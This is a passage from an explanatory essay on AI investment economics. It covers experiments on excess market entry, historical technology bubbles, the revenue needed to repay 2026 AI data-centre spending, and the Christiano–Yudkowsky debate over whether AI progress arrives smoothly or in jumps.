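These results are weaker evidence of excess entry than they first appear. Across all eight sessions, the average group loss in a skill-based round was only $1.56, close to the zero profit expected under free entry. Only the groups that had volunteered for a test of skill clearly entered too often. Those groups are probably the most like founders, though, since founders also choose to compete.

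Six of the eight original sessions contained only men. *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (Danková and Servátka, 2019) repeated the experiment in New Zealand with 59 men and 59 women and could not reproduce the main result. The average total profit was $29.27 with random ranks and $26.15 with skill-based ones, a gap about a sixth as large as the original and not statistically significant. Without the first two sessions, whose rounds were not directly comparable, the gap was slightly larger, but the evidence for it was still weak (p = 0.084). Volunteers who knew that skill would matter entered less often than the others, mainly because the women among them stayed out. In a second experiment, where the ranking depended on adding numbers, skill had no effect on entry.

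Danková and Servátka conclude that the original finding does not hold for groups of both sexes. But the men in their first experiment didn't respond significantly more to skill-based ranking than the women did, so the mix of sexes is probably not the whole explanation. Their participants also entered less often than those in the original study when ranks were random, which suggests the two sets of participants differed in other ways too.

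The kind of task may matter more than the size of the prize. Cain, Moore and Haran (2015), in *Making Sense of Overconfidence in Market Entry*, gave 160 people an easy quiz and a hard one and asked them which they wanted to compete on. One quiz carried a prize of $90 and the other $45. The easy quiz attracted 70 per cent of people when it had the larger prize and 64 per cent when it had the smaller, whereas theory predicts that two-thirds would choose whichever quiz had the larger prize. Of the 107 people who chose the easy quiz, 74 would have had higher expected winnings in the hard one. In a second experiment, Cain and colleagues asked half the participants to estimate their rivals' scores and choices before choosing, and this made no difference.

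People tend to think they are better than others at easy tasks and worse at hard ones, which would explain the crowding. An AI product that a few programmers can build in a month on a rented model might attract too many founders, while a much harder problem with a larger prize attracts too few. The experiment is less informative about the effect of prize size, because an entrant could expect to win only a few dollars in either competition, and the difference may have been too small for entrants to care about.

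Laferrière and colleagues found that too many people entered a market even when success didn't depend on skill. In groups of 14, people could take a safe 45 units or enter the market. If six entered, for instance, the market paid 200 units. In one version, the entrants shared this equally and got 33 each. In the other, one entrant picked at random took all 200. The average payoff for a given number of entrants was the same in both versions, but the first attracted 4.39 entrants on average and the second 6.08. Theory predicts about 3.5 if people care only about their average earnings, and fewer in the second version if they dislike risk. *Excess entry in an experimental winner-take-all market* (Fischbacher and Thöni, 2008), a similar earlier experiment, found that the excess grew with the size of the group.

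The participants predicted the number of entrants accurately, so they knew how much competition they would face. They also did not seem to enter for the pleasure of beating others, because people offered the same gamble alone, with the odds stated, took it about as often. Laferrière and colleagues think people enter because they give small probabilities too much weight. Someone who treats a one-in-six chance as if it were 24 per cent will value a gamble for 200 units at 48, and prefer it to a safe 45. If investors make the same mistake, a domain with one enormous winner will attract more money than one with the same average profit spread over many companies.

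Excess entry can occur without any bias. According to *Entrepreneurial Success and Failure*, it is an inevitable result of imperfect judgement and can happen even when every potential founder is underconfident. Suppose that entering a domain will lose $1 million, and that founders' estimates are right on average but vary with a standard deviation of $2 million. About 31 per cent of founders will expect a profit and enter. If every estimate were $1 million lower, about 16 per cent would still enter and lose money.

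Researchers disagree about how much overconfidence contributes to market entry. Grieco and Hogarth argue that it plays no role, and that people enter because they like unclear odds when the outcome depends on something they feel competent at. *The Impact of Overconfidence and Ambiguity Attitude on Market Entry* reports experimental evidence for both causes in markets that depend on skill. In *What Competition?*, actual founders explained their decisions mostly by their own competence and paid relatively little attention to their rivals.

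Professional investors have more experience than students in a laboratory, and they can spread their money over many companies. But the founders they back are often very confident. Cain and colleagues cite interviews with nearly 3,000 entrepreneurs, in which 81 per cent put their chance of success at 70 per cent or higher and a third said they were certain to succeed. A founder of any of the 20 companies in the free-entry example would have said 1 per cent. Founders' confidence is the best reason to doubt that rational bets on a large prize explain most business failures, though founders may exaggerate it in interviews.

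### The argument that underinvesting is the greater risk

The heads of large AI companies have defended their spending by arguing that investing too little is riskier than investing too much. In July 2024 Sundar Pichai, the head of Google and its parent Alphabet, told investors that the risk of underinvesting in AI was "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting, and that Alphabet could put any surplus equipment to other uses. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw a higher risk in moving too slowly. Alphabet's capital expenditure, its spending on long-lived assets such as data centres, rose from $32 billion in 2023 to about $91 billion in 2025.

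The argument is sound if the two losses are unequal enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company which builds earns $200 billion if demand is strong and loses $30 billion if demand is weak, after finding other uses for the equipment. Building is then worthwhile if the chance of strong demand is above 30/(200 + 30), or 13 per cent, by the same formula as for the driverless car. If the equipment has no other use and the loss is $100 billion, the chance has to be above 33 per cent. Pichai's point about other uses is more convincing for buildings and power supplies than for AI chips, which can become uncompetitive within a few years as newer chips come out.

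The argument that underinvesting is the greater risk can be right for each company even when acting on it leaves them all worse off. Imagine two companies in a Tullock contest for a market worth $400 billion, where each one's share of the market equals its share of the total spending. If both spend $50 billion, each gains $150 billion net. If one raises its spending to $100 billion, it gains $167 billion and its rival only $83 billion. The rival does better by matching the increase, which leaves each with $100 billion. Both were right about the risk, but they would have earned more if neither had acted on it. A further increase to $150 billion would lower the gain of whichever company tried it to $90 billion, so the argument justifies spending more than a timid rival but not spending without limit.

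Fear of a rival can also make a company skip the trial. Suppose the trial in the project from the beginning of this section had a 40 per cent chance of success instead. Committing everything at once would gain 50 on average, and waiting for the trial would gain 110. But if there is a 60 per cent chance that a rival will take the market during the trial, waiting gains only 38, so committing at once is better. If the rival also skips its trial for the same reason, each company's chance of taking the market is halved, and each loses 30 on average.

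## When investment exceeds what a domain can repay

Fear of a rival can make companies overspend even when they judge a market correctly. They and their investors can also overestimate what the market is worth. In an investment boom, funding for a technology rises far faster than its earnings, and people usually call the boom a bubble if prices later collapse. Prices can collapse even when investors were sensible, because most bets on a large prize fail even at fair odds. Judging whether investors have paid more than the technology can return is harder before prices fall.

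### How prices get too high

Investors can overpay for a whole domain even if they all agree on what it is worth. Suppose everyone expects one of ten companies to win a market worth $100 billion and the other nine to end up worthless. Together, the ten companies are worth $100 billion. But if each company has some investors who think it has a 40 per cent chance of winning, they will pay up to $40 billion for it. If these investors have enough money and nobody can bet against them, the ten companies sell for $400 billion in total.

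Haddad, Ho and Loualiche found signs of this kind of disagreement in data on more than a million patents. During bubbles, an innovation raised its creator's share price by 40 per cent more than later results justified. Competitors' share prices barely moved, although their profits suffered. The example would produce the same pattern, since a rival's new patent is unlikely to change the minds of a company's admirers.

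Newcomers can also copy earlier investors. Suppose a domain has an even chance of being profitable, and each investor does private research that gives the right answer 60 per cent of the time. They decide in turn, and each sees the earlier decisions but not the research behind them. If the first two both invest because their research was encouraging, the third should invest even if her own was discouraging, because two good results outweigh one bad one. Every later investor is in the same position. In an unprofitable domain, there is a 16 per cent chance (0.4 × 0.4) that the first two both get the wrong answer and everyone after them invests regardless of their own research. A rising share price weakens this effect, because later investors have to pay more and so need better evidence.

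A good story can also persuade investors to buy shares in a company that has no profits yet. *Bubbles and Crashes*, by Goldfarb and Kirsch, begins with eToys, an online toy shop whose shares cost $86 in February 2000. That price valued the company at $7.7 billion, 35 per cent more than the leading toy retailer, Toys "R" Us. eToys had sold $30 million of toys in 1999, as much as Toys "R" Us sold in a day. To justify its value at the same price-to-earnings ratio as Toys "R" Us, eToys would have needed a yearly profit of about $510 million, 17 times its 1999 sales. Its chief executive said that it was losing money on purpose to build its brand. Its shares had fallen to 9 cents by the time it closed in March 2001.

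### Technologies with and without bubbles

A list of famous bubbles can't show what causes them, because technologies that never had a bubble may have had the same features. Goldfarb and Kirsch, who teach business at the University of Maryland, therefore studied 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970, whether or not investors had speculated in them. For each, they looked at how companies tried to make money from it, what newspapers wrote about it and who could buy shares.

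In *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019), Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch concluded that a bubble around a technology is more likely when nobody knows who will profit from it, when investors can buy shares in companies tied to it alone, when a persuasive story about it spreads, and when many investors are novices.

In radio's early years, department stores broadcast programmes to attract shoppers, and the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) broadcast them to sell radio sets. Nobody knew whether stations, set makers or equipment makers would earn the profits, so investors could find a reason to buy shares in any of them. Investors in the telephone faced less uncertainty after the US Supreme Court upheld Alexander Graham Bell's patents, because only one company could then profit much from it.

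Some technologies also make better stories than others. It was easier to get excited about human flight than about Bakelite, the first synthetic plastic. After Charles Lindbergh flew across the Atlantic, 127 airline and aircraft companies went public. Inexperienced investors were common in the internet boom, even among professionals. Venture capitalists with less than five years in the business made 40 per cent of all venture investments in 2000, up from 10 per cent in the early 1990s.

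Goldfarb and Kirsch found a boom and bust in radio, and smaller ones in television and the telephone. RCA's shares rose from $43 in January 1926 to $568 in September 1929, then fell to $15 in 1932. Insulin, the laser and polyester had no boom, even though insulin transformed the care of sick children. The four conditions don't always lead to a bubble, and the book discusses some technologies that seemed likely to have a bubble but didn't.

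Electric lighting caused a bubble in London but not in Cleveland, Ohio. Charles Brush lit a public square in Cleveland with twelve electric lamps in 1879. Rich local businessmen funded his company and mostly kept their shares, which almost nobody traded. In London, investors put £7 million into electrical companies in the first five months of 1882. The London Stock Exchange listed small companies and gave buyers up to two weeks to pay, so people could buy shares they couldn't afford and hope to sell them before payment was due. In mid-May, shares of the British company that sold Brush's lamps lost £600,000 in value in three days. British law also limited local lighting monopolies to seven years at first, so how easily novices could buy shares may not have been the only important difference.

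Goldfarb and Kirsch call a boom and bust a "bubble" only if many novices were investing and a recognisable story was spreading, so it is partly true by definition that novices and stories accompany bubbles. They avoid this circularity when they compare the four conditions with price movements alone, but early prices are often hard to find or interpret. In 1879, for example, Bell's company could get only $50 for shares with a face value of $100, and within months it sold some for $600. Even after reconstructing later prices from old Boston newspapers, Goldfarb and Kirsch weren't sure whether to call this a bubble.

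Hindsight is an even bigger risk. Someone who knows that radio shares crashed may see more excitement in 1920s newspapers than was there, and a crash also leads people to write more about what came before it. Goldfarb and Kirsch tried to guard against this by settling on their method before applying it to 30 more recent technologies. But they already knew what had happened to most of those, and they had studied one of them, the internet, for years.

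Predictions about the future avoid this problem. When the book came out in 2019, Goldfarb said in Maryland Today's *Exploring Bubble Trouble* that bubbles were forming in machine learning and self-driving cars, and that Tesla was overvalued. The closures of Cruise and Argo AI suggest that he was largely right about self-driving cars. But Tesla's shares rose roughly twentyfold by the end of 2025, and investors kept putting money into machine learning. Goldfarb may still be right about both, since he gave no date, but an investor who acted on his warning in 2019 would have missed years of gains or lost heavily by betting against Tesla.

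Returns also depend on when an investor buys. *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (Sorescu, Sorescu and colleagues, 2018) examined 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000 and found bubbles in the share prices of the companies behind 73 per cent of them. Yet investors who bought at the start of a bubble and held until its end still earned above-normal returns on average. If a share rises from $100 to $400 and then falls to $150, the early buyer gains 50 per cent, while someone who bought at the top loses 62.5 per cent. The 73 per cent figure can't be used as the probability of a bubble in a new AI domain, because the sample contains only innovations that turned out to be important.

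### When a high price is reasonable

A high price can be reasonable even if it later collapses, because uncertainty about growth raises a company's average value. Suppose a company earns $1 million a year. If its earnings grow by 10 per cent a year, they will reach $2.6 million after ten years. If growth is equally likely to be zero or 20 per cent, earnings will be either $1 million or $6.2 million, which averages $3.6 million. The average growth rate is the same in both cases, but the uncertain company is worth more. If it fails to grow, its price falls sharply, although the earlier price was fair. The financial economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi used this idea in 2006 to argue that internet shares might not have been overpriced.

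*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) gives a different reason why prices might rise and then fall. In their model, a new technology is as likely to lower productivity as to raise it, so people try it on a small scale first, like the staged investor in the previous section. The whole economy adopts it only if the trial goes well. A failure during the trial would hurt hardly anyone, so diversified investors demand little extra return for that risk. As adoption becomes more likely, the technology's success or failure starts to affect everybody's wealth. Investors can no longer avoid the risk by owning other shares, so they demand a higher return and pay less for the same expected profit.

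Suppose a share is worth its expected yearly profit divided by the return investors demand. If the expected profit is $4 and investors demand 8 per cent, the share costs $50. Good news then doubles the expected profit to $8 and the price to $100. More good news raises the expected profit to $9 but also makes adoption likely, so investors now demand 12 per cent. The price falls to $75 even though the expected profit has risen.

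Investors in the model can't predict the fall. Most new technologies never change the whole economy, but researchers study the few that did, so they find a pattern that nobody at the time had reason to expect.

Pástor and Veronesi tested the model on internet shares, using the Nasdaq index to represent the new technology and the New York exchanges to represent the rest of the economy. The Nasdaq quadrupled between 1996 and March 2000, then fell back to its 1996 level by October 2002. The model predicts that a new technology's shares will move more with the rest of the market once investors can no longer avoid the technology's risk. When New York shares rose or fell by 1 per cent, the Nasdaq typically moved by 1 per cent in 1997 and by 2 per cent in mid-2002.

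They also studied American railways before the Civil War. Railway shares fell more than other shares in the years up to 1857, about when the railways expanded beyond the Mississippi. This evidence is weaker because they had monthly returns for at most five railway companies at a time before 1848, and because a financial panic in 1857 could also explain the falling prices.

The 2009 argument now looks weak. In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, Gutierrez and Ready (2026) reran the model with the original code and found that prices rise and then fall only if the economy has to decide on a fixed date whether to adopt the technology. Just before that date, a little good news can change the expected decision from never adopting to adopting immediately, so the return investors demand jumps. If adoption can happen at any time, each piece of news changes the expected date only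 slightly, and the price keeps rising. Gutierrez and Ready tested 16 combinations of plausible assumptions and found no bubble in any, though extreme assumptions could produce one.

The internet evidence doesn't fit the model well either. Profits should keep improving while prices fall, but Gutierrez and Ready found that internet companies' profitability fell sharply during the crash.

This criticism doesn't refute the simpler argument about uncertain growth. But with enough uncertainty that argument can justify almost any price, as Goldfarb and Kirsch point out, so it doesn't help much in deciding whether prices in a particular boom are too high.

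### British railways in the 1840s

British investors in the 1840s were right that railways would transform the country, but many of them lost money. The best early lines paid their shareholders about 10 per cent a year, and promoters suggested that new ones could do the same. Railway shares roughly doubled in price between 1843 and the summer of 1845. In 1846 Parliament passed 263 acts for new railway companies, which proposed about 9,500 miles of line. Companies spent about £44 million on construction in 1847, close to 7 per cent of national income. Goldfarb and Kirsch estimate that the boom was several times as large as the internet bubble, relative to the size of the economy.

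Even Charles Mackay, who had published a famous book about manias in 1841, got carried away by the railway boom. The historian Andrew Odlyzko found that Mackay's later newspaper articles supported it enthusiastically.

Investors usually paid for railway shares in instalments. A buyer might put down £5 for a £50 share and owe the other £45 whenever the company asked for it. The main benefit of staged investment is being able to stop when prospects get worse, but these shareholders had to keep paying. Some had to sell other shares to raise the money, which pushed prices down further. By 1850 railway shares had lost more than half of their peak value, and the average dividend was below 3 per cent. The trains carried plenty of passengers, but the new lines often cost more than planned and took traffic from one another.

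Companies never built about a third of the railway lines that Parliament approved between 1844 and 1846, but the rest eventually came to more than 6,000 miles, over half the length of Britain's network today. The original shareholders paid for these lines, though much of the benefit went to passengers and factories.

Morck (2021), in *Kindleberger Cycles & Economic Growth*, asks whether manias can be useful by increasing spending on corporate research. The return to society from this research is several times the return to the company that pays for it, so sensible investors fund too little. A mania may make up some of the shortfall, but it can also fund duplicate projects, such as a second railway between the same two towns. A mania can even delay a technology if its collapse leads to restrictive laws. After London's electrical companies collapsed, gas companies helped persuade Parliament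 to pass such a law, and London lacked electric light well into the 1890s while Paris and New York had it.

### What AI spending has to earn

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, 77 per cent more than the $410 billion they spent in 2025, according to a *Financial Times* count made after their first-quarter results. In July Amazon raised its plan to about $220 billion and Alphabet to between $195 billion and $205 billion, so the total is probably higher now. Forecasts lagged behind these plans. In March Fortune (2026) was still quoting a Goldman Sachs estimate of $539 billion for that year's AI capital expenditure, though that figure may cover a different group of companies.

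These are company plans, not audited results, and not all of the money is for AI. Amazon also builds warehouses, and all four companies need computers for services that have little to do with AI.

To see what $725 billion would have to earn, let C be the amount spent, r the yearly return investors want and n the number of years the equipment lasts. The surplus needed each year, after running costs, is

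C × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

To repay this investment over five years with a 10 per cent return, the companies need about $191 billion a year. If half of each dollar of revenue is left after running costs, they need $382 billion of extra revenue a year. If the equipment is worth using for only three years, they need $583 billion of extra revenue a year.

Chips and buildings probably have different useful lifetimes. *AI's double bubble trouble*, from the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, cites an estimate that about a third of AI capital expenditure goes on short-lived assets such as chips, which stay useful for the most advanced work for about three years. The last row of the table uses that estimate and an assumed lifetime of 15 years for everything else.

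| How long the $725 billion of assets last | Surplus needed each year | Revenue needed at a 50 per cent margin |
|---|---|---|
| Five years | $191 billion | $382 billion |
| Three years | $292 billion | $583 billion |
| A third for three years, the rest for 15 | $161 billion | $321 billion |

These figures cover only one year's spending. If the companies spent $725 billion every year on equipment that lasted five years, they would eventually be paying for five years' worth of equipment at the same time and would need about $1.9 trillion of revenue a year. If only three-quarters of the spending were for AI, the AI part would need about $1.4 trillion a year.

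AI developers' revenue is much smaller than this but is growing quickly. *Axios* reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue, a measure similar to a run rate, was near $70 billion. Reuters reported in August, citing a source, that Anthropic's run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Neither figure is audited, and both are larger than the revenue the companies will book for the year.

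Data centre owners receive only part of that $135 billion. If both developers spent 55 cents of each dollar on computing, as Anthropic did in the first half of 2026, they would pay about $74 billion a year, roughly a fifth of the $382 billion. The comparison is too pessimistic, because the four companies also sell computing to thousands of other customers and use AI to improve their own advertising and search. The companies don't publish enough detail to show how much this adds.

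The developers' losses are also hard to predict. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that OpenAI projected an operating loss of about $74 billion in 2028 and that Anthropic projected it would break even that year. But Anthropic made an operating profit, by its own adjusted measure, in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's projection may also be out of date, because its reported revenue has more than tripled since the end of 2025.

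In the long run, the money has to come from customers who find AI worth paying for. Fortune cites the consulting firm McKinsey's finding that 88 per cent of companies use AI regularly. But in McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, only 37 per cent reported any effect on their operating profits, slightly less than the 39 per cent in its 2025 survey. This is discouraging, but AI may still be useful to the others. If every company in an industry uses AI to cut costs and competition forces them all to cut prices, their profits stay the same and their customers benefit. No company could then easily stop paying for AI, because its costs would be higher than its rivals'.

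### Whether AI is a bubble

Paul Kedrosky, an investor and writer, argues in The Ringer's *Yes, AI Is a Bubble. There Is No Question* (2026) that AI is probably one of the five largest capital-spending bubbles. The four companies' planned spending for 2026 equals a little over 2 per cent of US output, well below the British railways' 7 per cent. But railway tracks last for decades, while AI companies must earn back the cost of their chips within a few years.

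The best argument that AI is a bubble is about profits. High earnings make share prices look less extreme, but Fortune reports the view that the bubble may be in the earnings themselves. Accounting rules make this plausible. Suppose a cloud company buys $60 billion of chips that cost $15 billion to make. The chipmaker books a $45 billion profit immediately, while the cloud company spreads its $60 billion cost over six years, which lowers its profit by $10 billion a year. Their combined profit rises by $35 billion in the first year, even if no customer ever uses the chips, and is then reduced by $10 billion in each of the next five years. While spending keeps growing, profits from new chip sales more than offset the costs from earlier purchases, but combined profits fall quickly if spending stops.

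US shares were also expensive by historical standards. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI* uses the Shiller ratio, which divides share prices by companies' average inflation-adjusted earnings over ten years. The paper lists five earlier periods when the ratio passed 30. US shares fell by 89 per cent after the first, in 1929, and by 49 per cent after the internet boom, when the ratio reached 44. After the three most recent periods, they fell by between 20 and 33 per cent. Five cases are too few to predict how far shares would fall next time, and the ratio does not predict when a fall would begin.

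AI also meets all four of Goldfarb and Kirsch's conditions. *Heuristics for assessing how much of a bubble AI is in* quotes a *Wired* article in which Goldfarb gave AI 8 on a scale from 0 to 8. That score is a warning, but it is not a probability, and Goldfarb had already seen a bubble forming in machine learning in 2019.

The best evidence against a bubble is that customers are paying. The journalist Derek Thompson found Kedrosky's argument convincing in 2025 but was less sure by March 2026, because AI companies' revenue was growing at a historic rate along with their spending. He cites the payments company Stripe, which said AI companies were growing revenue faster than any earlier generation of companies it had seen. Railway and internet companies, by contrast, built first and waited for revenue that often came too late. OpenAI's revenue run rate was about $6 billion in 2024 and above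 $20 billion in 2025, so $70 billion would mean it has roughly tripled each year.

*Understanding the LLM Bubble*, published in American Affairs in February 2026, argues that AI companies, like Uber, never offered a product that enough people would buy at a profitable price. This argument was more convincing before Anthropic made an adjusted profit. Uber is also an awkward comparison because it has made an operating profit every year since 2023, after losing tens of billions of dollars.

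If the two developers' payments for computing had to cover the whole $382 billion, their combined revenue would have to rise from $135 billion to about $695 billion. That would take about a year and a half if revenue kept tripling each year, and almost two and a half years if it only doubled. Tripling would leave time to earn a return on chips that last five years, but doubling would use up most of the useful life of chips that last three. Meanwhile, the companies would have bought more chips and would have to recover that cost too.

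On this evidence, the boom could still repay its cost, but only if revenue keeps growing at a rate that few industries have sustained for long. A crash in share prices would not prove that the investment had failed to pay off, because prices can fall a long way from an inflated peak while the industry remains profitable. The outcome may also differ between parts of the industry. Lichtenberg (2026), in *There isn’t just one AI bubble, strategist says*, reports one strategist's view that AI is producing a "rolling sequence of bubbles" instead of a single one.

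The rental price of old chips is one of the most useful things to watch. If customers in 2029 still pay well for chips installed in 2026, the companies will have five years or more to recover their money, and $382 billion a year will be closer to the right target than $583 billion. If rents collapse after three years because newer chips do the same work for much less, the higher figure will apply, even if people are using more AI than ever.

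## Whether heavy investment makes progress smoother

Heavy investment in AI may make the technology easier to forecast, even if the money never earns an adequate return. Christiano argued in 2021 that heavily funded technologies improve steadily and that sudden jumps happen mostly where few people work. If he is right, forecasters can use trends to judge when AI in a popular domain will become good enough for customers. Yudkowsky thought investors and researchers often overlook the idea that turns out to matter, so progress can jump even in a well-funded field.

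A jump, or discontinuity, is a sudden rise in some measure of progress that would have taken many years at the earlier rate. If batteries have been storing 5 per cent more energy each year and a new one stores 63 per cent more than the last, that is ten years of progress at once.

### The case for steady progress

Christiano argues that when a problem is worth a lot of money, many people work on it, and they try the easy and obvious improvements first. If a small change could make the product ten times better, somebody has probably already made it. The many improvements that remain are smaller, and different teams find them at different times, so together they add up to a steady trend.

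The last step relies on averaging. Suppose a year's progress is the sum of n independent improvements with the same average size, each with a standard deviation equal to that average. The standard deviation of the year's total is then 1/√n of its average, which is 50 per cent with four improvements and 5 per cent with 400. But averaging smooths progress this way only if no single improvement is much bigger than the rest. If small improvements add 10 points a year and each year also has a one-in-20 chance of producing an idea worth 50 points, progress will typically look smooth for many years and then jump by as much as five years of small improvements would add. Much of the dispute is about whether such ideas still turn up in crowded fields.

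Early products should also make each advance in AI smaller. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano argued that if a world-changing AI system is worth its cost, someone would probably have profited by spending half as much on a weaker one six months earlier.

Christiano contrasted innovation with industry. An innovation begins with a few people and a crude prototype, which may be far better than anything before it but rarely matters much yet. As it becomes useful, it attracts money and workers and turns into an industry that improves more predictably. He thought deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, had already become a typical industry.

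Astral Codex Ten illustrates the exception with a company that designs brilliant products but forgot to set up a sales department. When the chief executive notices, sales rise from almost nothing to millions of units overnight. A company that cared about profit would not have gone long without a sales department.

Christiano applied similar reasoning to Yudkowsky's favourite example of a jump, the evolution of humans from ape ancestors. Evolution had not been selecting apes for their ability to develop technology, so that ability could improve quickly once it began to matter. AI companies, by contrast, are already trying to make their systems useful. Yudkowsky replied that human evolution still proves that a small change in design can unlock many abilities at once. That is a good reason to think such jumps are possible, but an investor can't infer from a single case in biology how often they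 happen in commercial fields.

### AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Yudkowsky saw this as the kind of surprise that believers in steady progress fail to expect. Skilled forecasters had given AlphaGo about a 20 per cent chance of winning, and he admitted he had not disagreed with them.

Christiano thought the first AlphaGo was close to the existing trend. Go programs had improved by about one stone, a unit of playing strength, each year from 1980 to 2015. The version of AlphaGo that DeepMind described in early 2016 was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of 2012, and about one of those stones came from using more computing power during play.

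AlphaGo Zero, which followed in 2017, was much further ahead. Christiano estimated that it was about 3,200 points above the 2012 programs on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. Programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, so this was 16 years of progress in five years, or 11 years ahead of the trend. He lowered this figure to account for extra hardware and for ratings inflated by self-play, but acknowledged that he had also understated part of the gain. His final guess was ten years ahead, up from five or six when the conversation began.

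Christiano explained the jump in computer Go by saying that hardly anyone had worked on it before. Individual programmers and small teams had set the earlier records before a large laboratory arrived with Google's money and chips. This explanation is convincing, but it implies that a sudden rise in funding can cause a jump, even if steady high funding prevents one. Christiano accepted this, and said his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if spending on AI research rose from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year. An investment boom could therefore make progress less smooth while funding is still rising.

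### Yudkowsky's objections

In September 2021 share prices fell around the world because investors feared the collapse of Evergrande, a heavily indebted Chinese property developer. Yudkowsky had read about its troubles several weeks earlier. He argued that if wise investors made events unfold smoothly, they should have reacted sooner and more gradually. Financial markets have far more participants than the AI industry and are much easier to enter, so he saw even less reason to expect foresight to smooth AI progress. Christiano pointed out that the market had fallen only 1.5 per cent over a few days, after drifting down 2.5 per cent in the previous two weeks. Yudkowsky agreed that a 2 per cent move was close to noise, and said he had meant the wider swings around Evergrande itself.

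Evergrande's collapse is a good reason not to trust investors' foresight, but it is poor evidence about how technology improves. Traders who learn that a share will fall next month sell it today, so the price drops at once. Engineers, however, still have to spend years building a better chip after they learn that it is possible.

Yudkowsky argued more convincingly that a nearly complete technology can perform far worse than the finished one. He said that no cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin had 95 per cent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions, and that the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes did not just fly a bit more slowly than the 1903 aircraft that succeeded. He also compared AI with a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron produces slightly less than one new neutron on average and grows rapidly if it produces slightly more than one.

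A business can cross a similar threshold, where a small improvement in its technology causes a large jump in revenue. Suppose each new customer of an app persuades an average of 0.9 others to join. If the app starts with 1,000 customers, it ends up with about 10,000. If a small improvement raises the average to 1.1, the same 1,000 customers lead to about 182,000 after 30 rounds of referrals, and the number is still growing.

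Christiano replied that a newly working prototype usually needs much more development before it is important. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher in the discussion, restated his view using the first aircraft. The Wright brothers caused a jump in height flown, which almost nobody was trying to improve, but no sudden drop in the cost of travelling a mile, which a whole industry was trying to lower. Christiano regarded the atomic bomb as the most extreme exception, but noted that even the bomb took years of work and tens of billions of dollars.

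Yudkowsky also complained that people choose their trends after the fact. With Go, he suspected that someone had searched for a measure that made AlphaGo seem predictable, though Christiano answered that his graph dated from 2014. They also disagreed about the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1988 that a $10 million supercomputer would have enough power for a humanlike mind before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Yudkowsky thought Moravec had predicted computing power very well and almost everything else badly. Christiano read the same book as forecasting human-level AI in about 2030, which would make Moravec one of the more accurate forecasters of his time. That two careful readers disagreed about what a published forecast meant suggests it is easy to fit a trend to the past.

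Astral Codex Ten describes a related problem as "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps offering historical comparisons that support its view. Yudkowsky cited Bitcoin, nuclear weapons and AlphaGo, while Christiano cited chess programs, ships and the world economy.

Yudkowsky's most useful objection for investors may be that total spending is a poor guide to how crowded a particular approach is. Companies were spending billions on better software before AlphaGo, but almost none of that went to Go. A forecaster who calls AI well funded still has to ask how many people are working on the approach a domain needs.

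### The bet on a portfolio of trends

Yudkowsky said that in 2015 he could not have named Go as the trend that would break upward. He expected some trends to break upward but didn't know which, so he suggested something like insurance on a portfolio of them. He would pay Christiano a premium and collect if enough trends rose faster than expected. Cotra proposed that they simply pick a set of performance measures and bet on how many would break upward within two or three years.

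Yudkowsky and Christiano never agreed on terms for a bet. Each thought his view fit the present world, so both would have made short-term forecasts by extending recent trends, as any good forecaster would. Yudkowsky also worried about how to define a "break". Christiano offered to bet on almost any number and was frustrated that Yudkowsky claimed to have the better record without naming forecasts on which they differed.

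A portfolio of trends could have tested Yudkowsky's and Christiano's views much better than AlphaGo did. Suppose Yudkowsky gives each trend a 20 per cent chance of breaking upward and Christiano gives it 5 per cent, figures Christiano once used as an illustration. The table shows how strongly different results from 20 independent trends would favour one of them.

| Trends that break upward | Which view the result favours |
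|---|---|
| None of 20 | Christiano's, by about 31 to 1 |
| Two of 20 | Christiano's, by about 1.4 to 1 |
| Four of 20 | Yudkowsky's, by about 16 to 1 |

One new method can improve many scores at once, so trends in AI are not independent, and the real evidence would be weaker than this.

Christiano expected that within a few years it would be very surprising for one clever idea to help as much as quadrupling computing power. Yudkowsky asked whether the transformer, the 2017 design behind most modern chatbots, had been that big an advance. Christiano thought it probably had not until he looked at the original paper. The transformer had matched earlier systems on two translation tests, using roughly 100 times less computing power for training on one and 10 times less on the other. Those gains surprised him, and he counted them as evidence against his view. He still expected later gains to shrink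 as the field grew, while Yudkowsky expected more of the same size. Outsiders could check whether gains are shrinking if AI companies published how much computing power they used, but they often don't.

### How far an idea is from a product

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI safety, divided progress into new ideas and improvements to existing technology. The first version of a new idea is often only slightly better than the old method, so the idea may change the speed of progress without causing a jump. A trend therefore helps predict progress until the next new idea arrives, but predicts poorly after that.

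She also argued that turning an idea into a product takes less work in software. Someone who invents a new engine has to solve many small problems before it works reliably. Programmers can build on existing processors and operating systems, whose makers have already solved many such problems. With fewer small steps along the way, progress is less smooth, and competitors and investors have less time to react.

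Christiano answered that a new approach usually starts out worse than the old one and takes time to catch up. In a small field, nobody may notice it until it overtakes the old one, but in a large field people invest in it well before then. He gave solar power, digital computers and deep learning as examples.

How much warning there is depends on how good the new approach is at the start. Suppose an old method improves by 10 per cent a year and a new one doubles in quality each year. The new one takes the lead after nearly four years if it starts at a tenth of the old one's quality, but after about 14 months if it starts at half. Kosoy's point about software is a reason to think the shorter warning is more likely.

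Christiano also accepted that secrecy can make steady work look sudden. If a company puts 20 person-years into a project before announcing it, outsiders see a jump even though its staff saw gradual progress. He thought this was becoming rarer. But Kosoy noted that even if investors get a year's warning, a new approach could easily emerge within ten years. Such short warning is a serious limitation for anyone whose data centre or start-up needs five years to repay its cost.

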